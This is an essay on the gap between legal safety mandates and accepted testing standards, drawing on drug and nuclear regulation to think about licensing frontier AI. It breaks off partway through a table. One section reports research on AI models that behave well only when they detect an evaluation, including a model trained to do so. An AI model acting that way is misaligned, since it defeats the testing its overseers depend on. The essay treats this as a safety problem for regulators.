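# How long safety mandates wait for accepted evidence, and what that means for advanced AI

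## Mandates, accepted evidence and how to date the gap between them

Governments forbid companies to sell or run many products, including medicines, nuclear reactors, aircraft and cars, until someone has shown that the products are safe. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). A legislature can require proof of safety in one vote, but engineers, doctors and regulators may need years to agree on which test counts. How long this took in the past matters for AI because several proposals would require developers of the most advanced systems to prove safety before release, and there is not yet an agreed way to prove that such a system does what people intend.

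In the United States, for example, the *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred companies from selling a new drug without an approved application, and ordered officials to refuse approval where "substantial evidence" of the drug's effect was lacking. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". For some years, as Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drug applications, gave companies little guidance beyond letters explaining why it had turned an application down. It wrote a definition into its regulations only in 1970.

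William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, remembered that before the law, a company doctor would investigate a drug by leaving samples with a local physician, who would write back that he had tried them on eight patients and they "all got along fine". In an FDA history, Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, later called the demand for controlled studies "a revolutionary requirement". Experts had a fair idea of what a good study looked like, and witnesses had told Congress that it needed, at a minimum, a control group, random allocation of patients and safeguards against bias. But there was no published rule that an applicant could follow and an official could enforce.

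That missing rule is the evidentiary standard, the agreed answer to what test an applicant must run, who must run it, and how strong the result must be. A mandate is the binding rule that makes sale, licensing or operation depend on showing that a product meets a safety or performance requirement. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) say a standard needs both a limit on tolerable failure, which is a value judgement, and a method for checking that a product stays within that limit, which is engineering. Aviation has both, with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours for critical functions such as flight control. Levy and Perl find neither in the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention or the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. The NIST framework is voluntary, so it is not a mandate, and Levy and Perl are recommending their own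 verification method. Still, their description of what is missing closely fits the 1962 drug law.

The lag is the number of years from the mandate to the evidence, when the law is already in force but the proof is not yet available. Lawyers more often worry about the opposite delay, in which technology outruns legislation. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) calls that delay by its established name, the "pacing problem".

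### Dating the gap

The gap starts when a legislature or agency adopts the binding rule, not when the rule takes effect. Bills, speeches and voluntary codes do not count. If a field has several laws, the gap starts with the first one that required the kind of evidence in question. For example, a 1938 law required American drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but only the 1962 law required them to show that a drug worked, so the gap for effectiveness starts in 1962.

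Three events then give three readings:

- The first usable test is the first published criterion or procedure that a regulator held applicants to. A draft does not qualify, and nor does advice that applicants could ignore.
- The settled standard is the point at which regulator, courts and industry treat one form of evidence as the normal proof. This takes judgement. A court ruling may mark it, or the year in which applicants stop offering anything else, and sometimes a range of years is more honest than a single one.
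- A major correction is a later change that regulators made because the settled standard had missed or misjudged something important. Routine updates do not count. A field without one may have a good standard, or may not have found the flaw yet.

An invented example shows how much the choice of dates matters. A country's ministry publishes a voluntary safety code for gas boilers in 1970. In 1980 parliament bans the sale of any boiler that its maker has not shown to be safe. In 1984 the ministry publishes a test (run the boiler for eight hours and measure the carbon monoxide) and begins rejecting boilers that fail. Makers challenge the test in court and propose alternatives until 1994, when the last lawsuit ends and everyone uses one revised version. In 2003, after several deaths, the ministry discovers that its test never covered a blocked flue, and rewrites it.

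| Reading | Year | Lag from the 1980 law | Lag from the 1970 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable test | 1984 | 4 years | 14 years |
| Settled standard | 1994 | 14 years | 24 years |
| Major correction | 2003 | 23 years | 33 years |

A supporter of early mandates could truthfully report a gap of four years, and an opponent fourteen, for the same boilers and the same law. Starting from the voluntary code adds ten years to every figure. To judge what a mandate can bring about, 1980 is the right start, because nothing forced the makers to prove anything before then. The right end point depends on the purpose, since 1984 matters to an official who needs some basis for saying no, while 2003 matters to a family with a blocked flue.

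### Why licensing depends on a test

The strictest kind of mandate is pre-approval licensing, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator agrees. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call it approval regulation and define it by two linked powers. The regulator makes the firm run tests before a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A firm has much less reason to test to a regulator's specification if the regulator cannot stop the product, and a regulator without test results has little basis for refusing approval.

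Legislators changed the default for drug approval in 1962. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not responded within sixty days, which the agency could extend to 180. After 1962 the company needed a positive decision, so the lack of an agreed test became a problem for every company that wanted to sell a drug. A regulator in that position can refuse all applicants, approve on its reviewers' own judgement, or apply interim criteria, which are provisional requirements that hold while experts still dispute the final standard.

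Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage to show what made drug testing workable in the long run. Doctors know that drugs can cause it and can detect it, and trials enrol enough patients for statisticians to estimate its probability. Little of this holds for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Carpenter and Ezell judge that the poor match between AI evaluation and a world of "large samples and well-defined risks" is perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA-style regime. They add that this does not prove such a regime impossible, since tests may improve.

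Proposals for such a regime have come anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines approval regulation for frontier AI, drawing on the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a release gate at which regulators could eventually authorise or hold back high-risk models based on independent tests. Government institutes and standards bodies are still working out the technical details of those tests. A legislature that enacted the gate before those details were settled would repeat the order of events in 1962, when the legal requirement came first.

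Whether that order is a mistake depends on how a mandate affects the science. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a mandate can help, because a regulator usually sets a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so firms run more tests. But they also report that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, fields with their own momentum. Junod writes that in the early decades, disasters expanded the agency's legal powers, but the methods for evaluating safety and effectiveness did not advance any faster as a result.

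### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Tests of AI systems assess what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call capabilities and propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do when given the chance. A model may be able to instruct someone in building a bioweapon and still decline to do so.

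Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. It is therefore a propensity, and it does not automatically improve as a system becomes more skilled. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models under pressure while they act as agents (systems that can use tools and take actions), found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour. Many of the models avoided risky actions only when the cues of harm were explicit.

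One success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Similarly, one bad act shows that a model will sometimes misbehave, but a thousand good ones show only how it behaves in the conditions the testers chose. A regulator who wants assurance that a model cannot help with a bioweapon therefore has to prove a negative, as does one who wants assurance that a model is aligned. The first regulator can at least test harder, by hiring experts and giving the model better tools. Testing harder helps less with alignment, because the cases of most interest are those in which nobody is testing the model.

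*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this difficulty mathematically. Let E be a finite test procedure and θ a hypothesis about how the system is disposed to behave in every situation. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution P_θ over the results observable under E. The test can verify θ only if every rival hypothesis θ′ implies a different distribution (P_θ′ ≠ P_θ). Suppose the system receives a signal Z that carries information about whether a test is under way (formally, the mutual information I(Z;E) is above zero). A system that behaves well whenever Z points to a test, and arbitrarily otherwise, can produce exactly the same results as an aligned system, so more tests of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

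To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. Because it was trained for this purpose, it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. The theorem also assumes that the system can hold such a two-sided policy and that testers see only inputs and outputs. Even under these assumptions, behavioural tests can catch violations and put bounds on behaviour in the conditions tested.

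Drug regulators never had quite this problem, because a drug has the same chemistry in the trial and in the pharmacy. Patients' and doctors' expectations can bias a trial, so researchers hide who received the drug. An AI model may behave differently under test than in use, so evaluators of alignment may have to hide the test from the model itself.

Measuring propensities is also new. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts value alignment as a propensity and attributes the neglect of propensities to the lack of a proper formal model, which testers already had for abilities. Propensities are hard to measure partly because more is not always better. A system with very little risk aversion is reckless, one with too much is paralysed, and both fail at the task, so the tester has to find an acceptable range rather than set a pass mark. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies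 further test items and notes that the EU's AI Code of Practice already suggests considering propensities.

### What four industries can and cannot show

Drugs, nuclear power, aviation software and car emissions are a small, non-random sample. All four are well known, which may mean that their regulatory fights were unusually long or bitter. The cases are also mostly American. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulators long accepted weaker experiments and thinner dossiers before they moved towards American practice, so the gap between mandate and accepted evidence for the same products would differ in Europe.

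All four industries in the comparison also survived. Where a product never met its standard, there is no settled proof to date, so the case drops out. The historian Matthew Oram describes such a case in drug regulation. Psychiatrists in the 1960s were studying LSD as an aid to psychotherapy, and the usual explanation for the decline of that research is the scandal over recreational use. Oram gives equal weight to the researchers' difficulty in establishing that the treatment worked, after the 1962 law made controlled trials the route to market. Leaving out cases like this makes the measured lags look shorter than they would in the full record. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one from famous disputes, and four cases are too few to tell which is stronger.

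A bigger limit is that many of these industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes. These included a medicine that killed over 100 Americans in 1937, the thalidomide births, and a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. (Early aviation is a partial exception, as industry leaders championed the federal act of 1926.) Societies absorbed those losses and rewrote the rules. Gailmard and colleagues expect many AI risks to become apparent only after release too, so regulators would again be correcting their tests after the fact. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI harms may create conditions "from which it is hard to escape". If they are right, the time to a major correction is a poor guide for AI, because the error that prompts the correction might be impossible to fix.

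Counting the lag from the mandate also leaves out the time researchers had spent developing a method. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill published his randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1948, fourteen years before Congress asked for well-controlled studies in 1962, so the FDA already had a method to adopt.

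## Drugs: from the 1962 effectiveness law to the controlled trial

Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without sending the government any information about it. To get a worthless product off the market, officials had to prove in court that its maker intended to cheat the buyer. In the 1930s they brought a case against Banbar, a horsetail extract that a former shirt salesman marketed for diabetes. The salesman produced letters from grateful customers, and the government produced death certificates showing that some of them had died of diabetes. Junod reports that the court still found no intent to defraud, so Banbar stayed on sale, although doctors already had insulin.

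A Tennessee firm, S.E. Massengill, sold a sulfa drug mixed with a chemical relative of antifreeze, and 107 people died. President Roosevelt signed the resulting safety law, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, on 25 June 1938 (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

### Approval by default

A company applying under the 1938 Act sent the FDA the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods, its labelling and reports of any clinical investigations. Congress asked for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying the methods. An application took effect unless the FDA objected in time, so a drug went through if its reviewer was unsure or too busy to object.

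The Act gave the FDA no direct power over effectiveness. Officials gained some indirect power by treating useless remedies for cancer and diabetes as unsafe, reasoning that a drug's dangers need some possible benefit to offset them. But they could not require a controlled trial. When FDA scientists published advice on trial design in a medical journal in 1944, it carried a disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation".

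Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies, showed the risk of approving drugs by default. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application, had to keep finding grounds to object because it would otherwise have been approved automatically. She did, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. But its sponsor had given samples to thousands of doctors, who passed them to patients without telling them that the drug was experimental. More than a dozen American babies are thought to have been harmed as a result.

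A stubborn reviewer had used the old safety law to keep thalidomide off the market. The demand for proof of effectiveness came mainly from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had held since 1958, at first about drug prices. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, and senators began to ask what that research involved. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, told them that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". The bill had been stuck for years. After thalidomide, Kelsey recalled, Congress passed it almost at once, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962.

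The new law ended approval by default, but its standard for effectiveness, "substantial evidence", was lower than it sounds. A former FDA chief counsel said that lawyers use the term to mean something between "a scintilla and a preponderance". The law's force came from the accompanying phrase about adequate and well-controlled investigations, which negotiators agreed on at the last minute. The industry side did not understand what it had agreed to, but a government lawyer did, remarking that the wording "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'".

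### A method that existed but that few companies used

The post-war British government could not afford enough streptomycin for every patient with tuberculosis, and Hill and his colleagues used the shortage to justify allocating the drug at random in their trial. Random allocation matters because doctors who choose which patients get a new treatment tend to pick the healthier ones, which makes the treatment look more effective than it is. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Hill's team did not blind the trial, because that would have meant giving the bed-rest group months of useless injections.

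Hill and American colleagues such as Harry Gold then worked out general criteria for trials: formal rules for selecting patients, random allocation, double-blinding (neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug), fixed doses and observations at regular intervals. By the early 1960s researchers had tested treatments for blood pressure, heart disease and cancer this way, some of them on tens of thousands of patients.

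Most of the drug industry worked differently. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. The FDA was not ahead of the companies either. Junod writes that officials at the Veterans Administration and the National Institutes of Health knew more about good trials in the early 1960s than the FDA did. The 1962 law therefore brought firms' ordinary practice up to the best practice of the day, which is a much smaller job than creating a method. Public money was improving the best practice regardless of the law. Medical and scientific research funding in the United States rose from $161 million in 1950 to over $2.5 billion in 1968.

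### From a phrase to a rule

By 1963 the FDA already had rules requiring animal data before human testing and dividing trials into phases, from a few dozen people to several thousand. It was slower to specify what companies had to prove about effectiveness. Some officials feared that if they helped a company design its trial, they could not judge the results neutrally afterwards.

Congress told the FDA to review every drug it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 for evidence that the drug worked. The agency could not do this by itself, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose thirty expert panels gave each claim for each drug one of six grades, from "effective" to "ineffective". According to the Supreme Court's later summary, the panels judged some 16,500 claims for about 4,000 drugs and found substantial evidence for only 30% of the claims. Just 434 drugs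 earned a good grade on every claim.

The panels could only advise, and the drugs stayed on sale until the FDA removed them one by one. An early target was Panalba, Upjohn's fixed combination of two antibiotics. Upjohn won a court order that temporarily blocked the withdrawal. The FDA now faced potentially thousands of formal hearings, one for every drug it wanted to remove, and at each hearing a company could argue again about what counted as a well-controlled study.

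To get around this, Herbert Ley, then head of the FDA's Bureau of Medicine and later the agency's commissioner, backed a plan to define a well-controlled study and refuse a hearing to any company that could not show it was likely to have one. William Beaver, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, is credited with the first draft of the rule. The FDA published it in September 1969, and the drug makers' trade association sued. In January 1970 a federal court in Delaware set the rule aside because the agency had not first asked for public comment. The FDA reissued it on 8 May 1970 after a comment period, and the courts upheld it.

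The rule was more permissive than its reputation suggests. It accepted comparisons with a placebo, no treatment, another active drug, or records of earlier patients. It did not require the double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, which became the "gold standard" through professional custom. The FDA did exclude uncontrolled studies as "not acceptable evidence to support claims of effectiveness", which ruled out the kind of dossier that companies had been submitting for decades. A company that wanted to keep an old drug on the market also needed positive results from at least two studies.

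This was the first usable test, and it came seven years and seven months after the mandate. The FDA pushed for it because it needed to avoid thousands of hearings over old drugs.

The effect was immediate, and by the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and granted none. The full clean-up took much longer. It eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations, some of which patients had been buying since the 1940s.

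Hynson, Westcott & Dunning's case reached the Supreme Court after the FDA withdrew approval of its drug Lutrexin without a hearing. Doctors prescribed Lutrexin for menstrual pain and threatened miscarriage. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, decided on 18 June 1973, the justices accepted the 1970 rule as a proper reading of the 1962 phrase. They agreed that doctors' belief in a drug was no substitute for controlled evidence, and that the FDA could refuse a hearing when a company's evidence plainly fell short. Hynson still got a hearing, because the Court thought its studies were enough to justify one.

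The Court also held that the FDA could reject a study on its face only for failing one of the rule's precise requirements. If a requirement called for judgement, a company could still demand a hearing. Regulators in other fields have the same problem, because a vague criterion can guide an expert reviewer but is a poor basis for refusing an applicant without a hearing.

The Hynson ruling settled the legal standard ten years and eight months after the law, but practice lagged behind. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, remembered that applications from around that time often had no protocol and almost never had a statistical plan. During the late 1970s the agency worked with outside advisers and industry on nearly thirty guidelines, each describing the trials it expected for one class of drug, such as antidepressants. Someone who cares more about company practice than court rulings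 could reasonably date the settled standard to around 1980.

### Why two trials

In the 1962 law, Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA came to expect at least two. *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence* quotes the agency's wording, "each convincing on its own". The FDA expected two partly because an ineffective drug is less likely to pass two trials by chance than one.

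To analyse a trial, statisticians first suppose that the drug does nothing. They then work out how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable as the one observed. If the answer is below 2.5%, the trial counts as a success. (Researchers usually describe this as a two-sided test at 5%, with the effect in the right direction.) By construction, then, a useless drug passes one trial with probability 0.025, or 1 time in 40. If the drug has to pass two independent trials, the probability is

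0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625,

which is 1 in 1,600. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* calls this the two-trials rule.

The figure holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* points out that the FDA never specified how many trials a company may run to get its two successes. With three attempts, the chance that a useless drug succeeds at least twice is 3 × 0.025² × 0.975 + 0.025³, or about 1 in 540. With five attempts, it is about 1 in 170. If one success out of two trials is enough, as the paper says it was for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, a useless drug passes about 1 time in 20, more often than with a single trial.

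Nor does 1 in 1,600 tell a patient how likely an approved drug is to be useless. That depends on how many useless drugs go into trials in the first place. Suppose companies test 1,000 candidates, and each trial detects a drug that really works 80% of the time. The expected numbers are:

| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
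|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 100 | two | 64 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 500 | one | 400 | 12.5 | 3% |
| 500 | two | 320 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

If only a tenth of candidates work, dropping the second trial lets many ineffective drugs onto the market. If half of them work, the second trial removes about a dozen ineffective drugs but also keeps eighty effective ones from patients. Much of the current argument about the FDA's standard is about which half of this table describes modern drug development.

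A second trial, run by other doctors on other patients, can also expose faults in the first that no probability calculation would reveal, such as broken blinding or a badly chosen comparison group. The table does not show this benefit.

### What the trials missed

This arithmetic concerns only benefit. A trial large enough to show that a drug works may be far too small to show that it is safe. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the harm affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size would most likely record no deaths from a drug that kills 1 patient in 10,000, but the drug would kill about 100 of every million people who took it. Short trials also miss harms that take years to appear. Harms that resemble common illnesses are especially easy to miss, since a doctor who sees a heart attack in an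 elderly patient has little reason to blame a painkiller.

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and Merck sold it as easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. In 2000 a trial in about 8,000 patients confirmed that advantage but also found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether that was right. The FDA could ask Merck for a stronger label but could not order one, and the new wording appeared only in April 2002.

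The answer came from a trial that Merck had started to see whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. This one did have a placebo group, and it ran for up to three years. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The difference became clear only after about eighteen months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

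The controlled trial had worked well here once someone ran it for long enough against the right comparison, but monitoring after approval was weak. The FDA relied mainly on reports from companies and on MedWatch, a voluntary scheme launched in 1993 for doctors and patients to report suspected harms. Such reports can reveal an unusual new illness but are bad at detecting a modest rise in a common one, because nobody knows how many cases to expect.

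Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which President Bush signed on 27 September 2007. The act allowed the FDA to require companies to run safety studies after approval, order label changes, and restrict how a risky drug was used. Congress also told the agency to build a system for searching large collections of health records for signs of harm. The major correction thus came just under forty-five years after the mandate.

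Anyone who counts needless delay as an error of the standard could date its first major correction to 1992, thirty years after the law, instead of 2007. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, after AIDS patients who expected to die within months argued that the agency was making them wait too long for proof. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale because it improves a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure such as tumour shrinkage or immune-cell count that should predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit with further studies. The 2007 date fits a safety mandate better because, of the two episodes, only Vioxx showed that the standard was letting serious harm through. Accelerated approval also made interim criteria a permanent part of drug regulation, by accepting weaker evidence at first on the condition that stronger evidence follows.

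### The retreat from two trials

Congress had already loosened the two-trial expectation in 1997, when it allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can include laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. The FDA used this permission increasingly often. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

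In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They accept that a second trial cuts false successes from 250 to 6 in 10,000, but argue that this mattered most when companies were testing substances they barely understood. In their view, developers now know much more about how a drug acts before they start a large trial, so the candidates they test come from a better pool, in terms of the table above. They add that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that a single pivotal trial can cost between $30 million and $150 million. The FDA could still ask for a second trial, for example where a drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial measured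 only a short-term outcome.

Prasad and Makary's claim about the pool of candidate drugs is the weak point in their argument, because they don't estimate how often modern candidates fail. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug so effective that its arrival is visible in national death rates. A drug like that would pass almost any test, so it is poor evidence about marginal drugs, for which a second trial is worthwhile.

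Former officials objected to the procedure as much as to the substance. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, said that a two-page opinion piece was no replacement for a detailed explanation. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was calmer. He said that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supportive evidence, but that such a short article could not cover everything that has to be settled in a policy.

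Both authors had left the agency by the end of May. In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft explains how programmes "across disease areas" can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence, and it puts that route before the two-trial route, which came first in the 2019 version. It does not adopt the one-trial default. In late August the FDA still labelled the draft "Not for implementation".

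The status of February's one-trial article is unclear. In July, Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, told a member of Congress that two other journal articles by the same pair were not agency policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking*. The report does not list the one-trial article among them. Diamantas has since resigned, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported on 1 December that Sara Brenner would replace him.

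The FDA has therefore changed its emphasis but not its rule. The statute has allowed approval on a single trial since 1997, and reviewers often accepted one well before it was announced as the default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) expects the new draft to leave much to individual review divisions' judgement, so two companies with similar evidence might get different answers. The definition published in 1970 was meant to reduce that kind of uncertainty.

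## Nuclear power: from the 1954 licensing law to the core cooling rule

The FDA wrote its 1970 rule around a kind of trial that researchers had already run on tens of thousands of patients. American nuclear regulators had less earlier work to draw on. When President Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954, no American company owned a power reactor, and most experience with reactors came from small government machines.

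Congress passed the Act to start a nuclear power industry. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, attributes Congress's hurry largely to fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead. The Act let private firms into a field the government had monopolised, and it made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Before licensing a plant, the AEC had to find that it would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Commission took this to mean "reasonable assurance" of protection, but neither phrase specified what an applicant had to test.

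### Licensing by judgement

The AEC judged early applications one at a time. Manufacturers were proposing several rival designs, and engineers did not yet know how years of radiation would affect the metal in a reactor, or exactly how water would react with hot uranium. A utility needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later, so it could begin building while safety questions were still open. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, both reviewed each proposal. The committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

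The weakness of this arrangement showed that same year. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The expert panel thought there was too little information to say it would be safe. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he had agreed to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Unions challenged it, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC and accepted "reasonable assurance" as a fair reading of the Act.

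Regulators could rely so heavily on judgement because they also kept reactors away from cities and required a containment building, a large and often domed structure around the reactor. If the experts were wrong about the reactor itself, the building would hold the radioactivity in, so nobody had to prove that every other safety system would work.

### Why containment stopped being enough

Utilities then began ordering much bigger plants. The industry had operating experience with units of about 200 megawatts or less, but from 1963 to 1969 the AEC issued permits for 38 units of more than 515 megawatts, most of them between 800 and 1,100. From 1965 to 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

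Reactor size mattered because of decay heat. Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps producing heat, a few per cent of full power at first and less over time. Water has to keep carrying that heat away. A larger core produces more of it, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion.

The accident that worried the experts begins when a large pipe breaks and the reactor's high-pressure water rushes out, much of it as steam. Engineers call this initial event a loss-of-coolant accident. The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, known as cladding. Without water the cladding heats up. Once it is hot enough it reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. Brittle tubes may shatter when cold water finally hits them, and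 broken fuel is harder to cool than an intact bundle. If no water arrives, the core melts. Every plant had an emergency core cooling system of pumps, tanks and pipes to refill the reactor in time.

In October 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that a core melt was improbable but could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. The containment, meant as a backstop, now depended on emergency cooling systems that hardly anyone had tested.

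### A core nine inches long

The AEC had planned a proper test since the early 1960s: building a small reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), and deliberately draining it. Poor management, a redesign and budget cuts delayed the project, and the AEC moved money from it to the breeder programme.

Researchers preparing for LOFT ran a series of smaller experiments called Semiscale in late 1970 and early 1971. They used electric heaters to imitate a reactor core, at a length of nine inches instead of the 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break, then injected the emergency coolant. Steam pressure inside the vessel kept the new water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

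Semiscale was a poor model of a real plant. Its core was a sixteenth of the proper length, and the channels that steered the water were quite different. But engineers had not predicted the result, so they could not rely on their calculations for a real plant either. The AEC could not run a realistic test because LOFT was years from completion, and it could not easily shut down an industry based on results from a nine-inch model.

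According to Walker, the AEC first tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing the agency to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

### The interim criteria

On 29 June 1971 the AEC published "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling. The criteria took effect at once, and the AEC invited comments only afterwards. Four months earlier it had adopted general design criteria, one of which required "abundant emergency core cooling" without saying how much cooling that meant. The interim criteria included numerical limits. An applicant had to calculate the course of a loss-of-coolant accident and show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C), that no more than 1% of the core's cladding would react with water or steam, that the core would keep a shape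 that water could cool, and that cooling would continue for as long as the fuel needed it.

This was the first usable test, and it came sixteen years and ten months after the mandate. One could also fairly count from October 1967, when the AEC's own task force found that containment might not hold, which gives three years and eight months. The longer figure is the one comparable with the drug case, because applicants had been required to prove safety since 1954. The shorter one shows how quickly a regulator could produce a test once it was unable to rely on containment.

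The AEC stated in the interim criteria that further experiments might change the temperature limit. It described some acceptable methods of calculation but let applicants propose others. Some utilities would have to run their reactors at lower power to meet the criteria. The AEC applied this provisional test to a whole industry, including plants that were already running, whereas the FDA's later accelerated approval provisionally accepted weaker evidence one drug at a time.

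The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the criteria with reservations. Its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) called them "an interim solution only". The committee wrote that some provisions were clearly cautious and others might not be, but that on balance they were cautious enough for the time being. It wanted more experiments, and better cooling systems in new plants even where the existing designs met the criteria.

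The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969, was harsher and called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". In the Environmental Law Reporter's (1973) summary, opponents of one plant argued that the AEC had based the criteria on "presumptions and beliefs". Some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts but expressed them more mildly.

### Two years of argument

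To avoid repeating the same dispute over every licence, the AEC opened a single hearing for all plants in January 1972. Four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, the AEC's regulatory staff and the Consolidated National Intervenors took part. The Intervenors were a coalition of about sixty organisations and individuals, most of whom wanted stricter rules. The hearing took 125 days by the Commission's count and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Commission heard final arguments in October 1973.

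The procedure was unusual for the time because opponents could question the government's experts. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) records that the coalition had more than fifty of the first 122 days to do so. The staff released drafts and internal memoranda and called twelve witnesses from two AEC contractors, including some who disagreed with the staff. It also put on record the views of two staff members who largely rejected its original position.

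Newspapers reported that the AEC had harassed employees who argued for strict standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. *No Undue Risk*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, leaves open whether the AEC interfered. But it accepts that safety research had to compete for money with more popular development work, and that the staff struggled to write well-founded criteria because they lacked important data.

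The AEC also barred the hearing from considering what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident or how likely one was. Participants had to assume that a pipe had already broken and ask only whether the cooling would work. This made the argument manageable, but it also meant that the 22,000 pages of testimony contained nothing of substance about how accidents start, an omission that mattered in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

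### The 1974 rule

The Commission announced its decision on 28 December 1973 and published the rule a week later in the Federal Register (1974), the government's daily record of new regulations.

| Requirement | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, January 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point on the cladding | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
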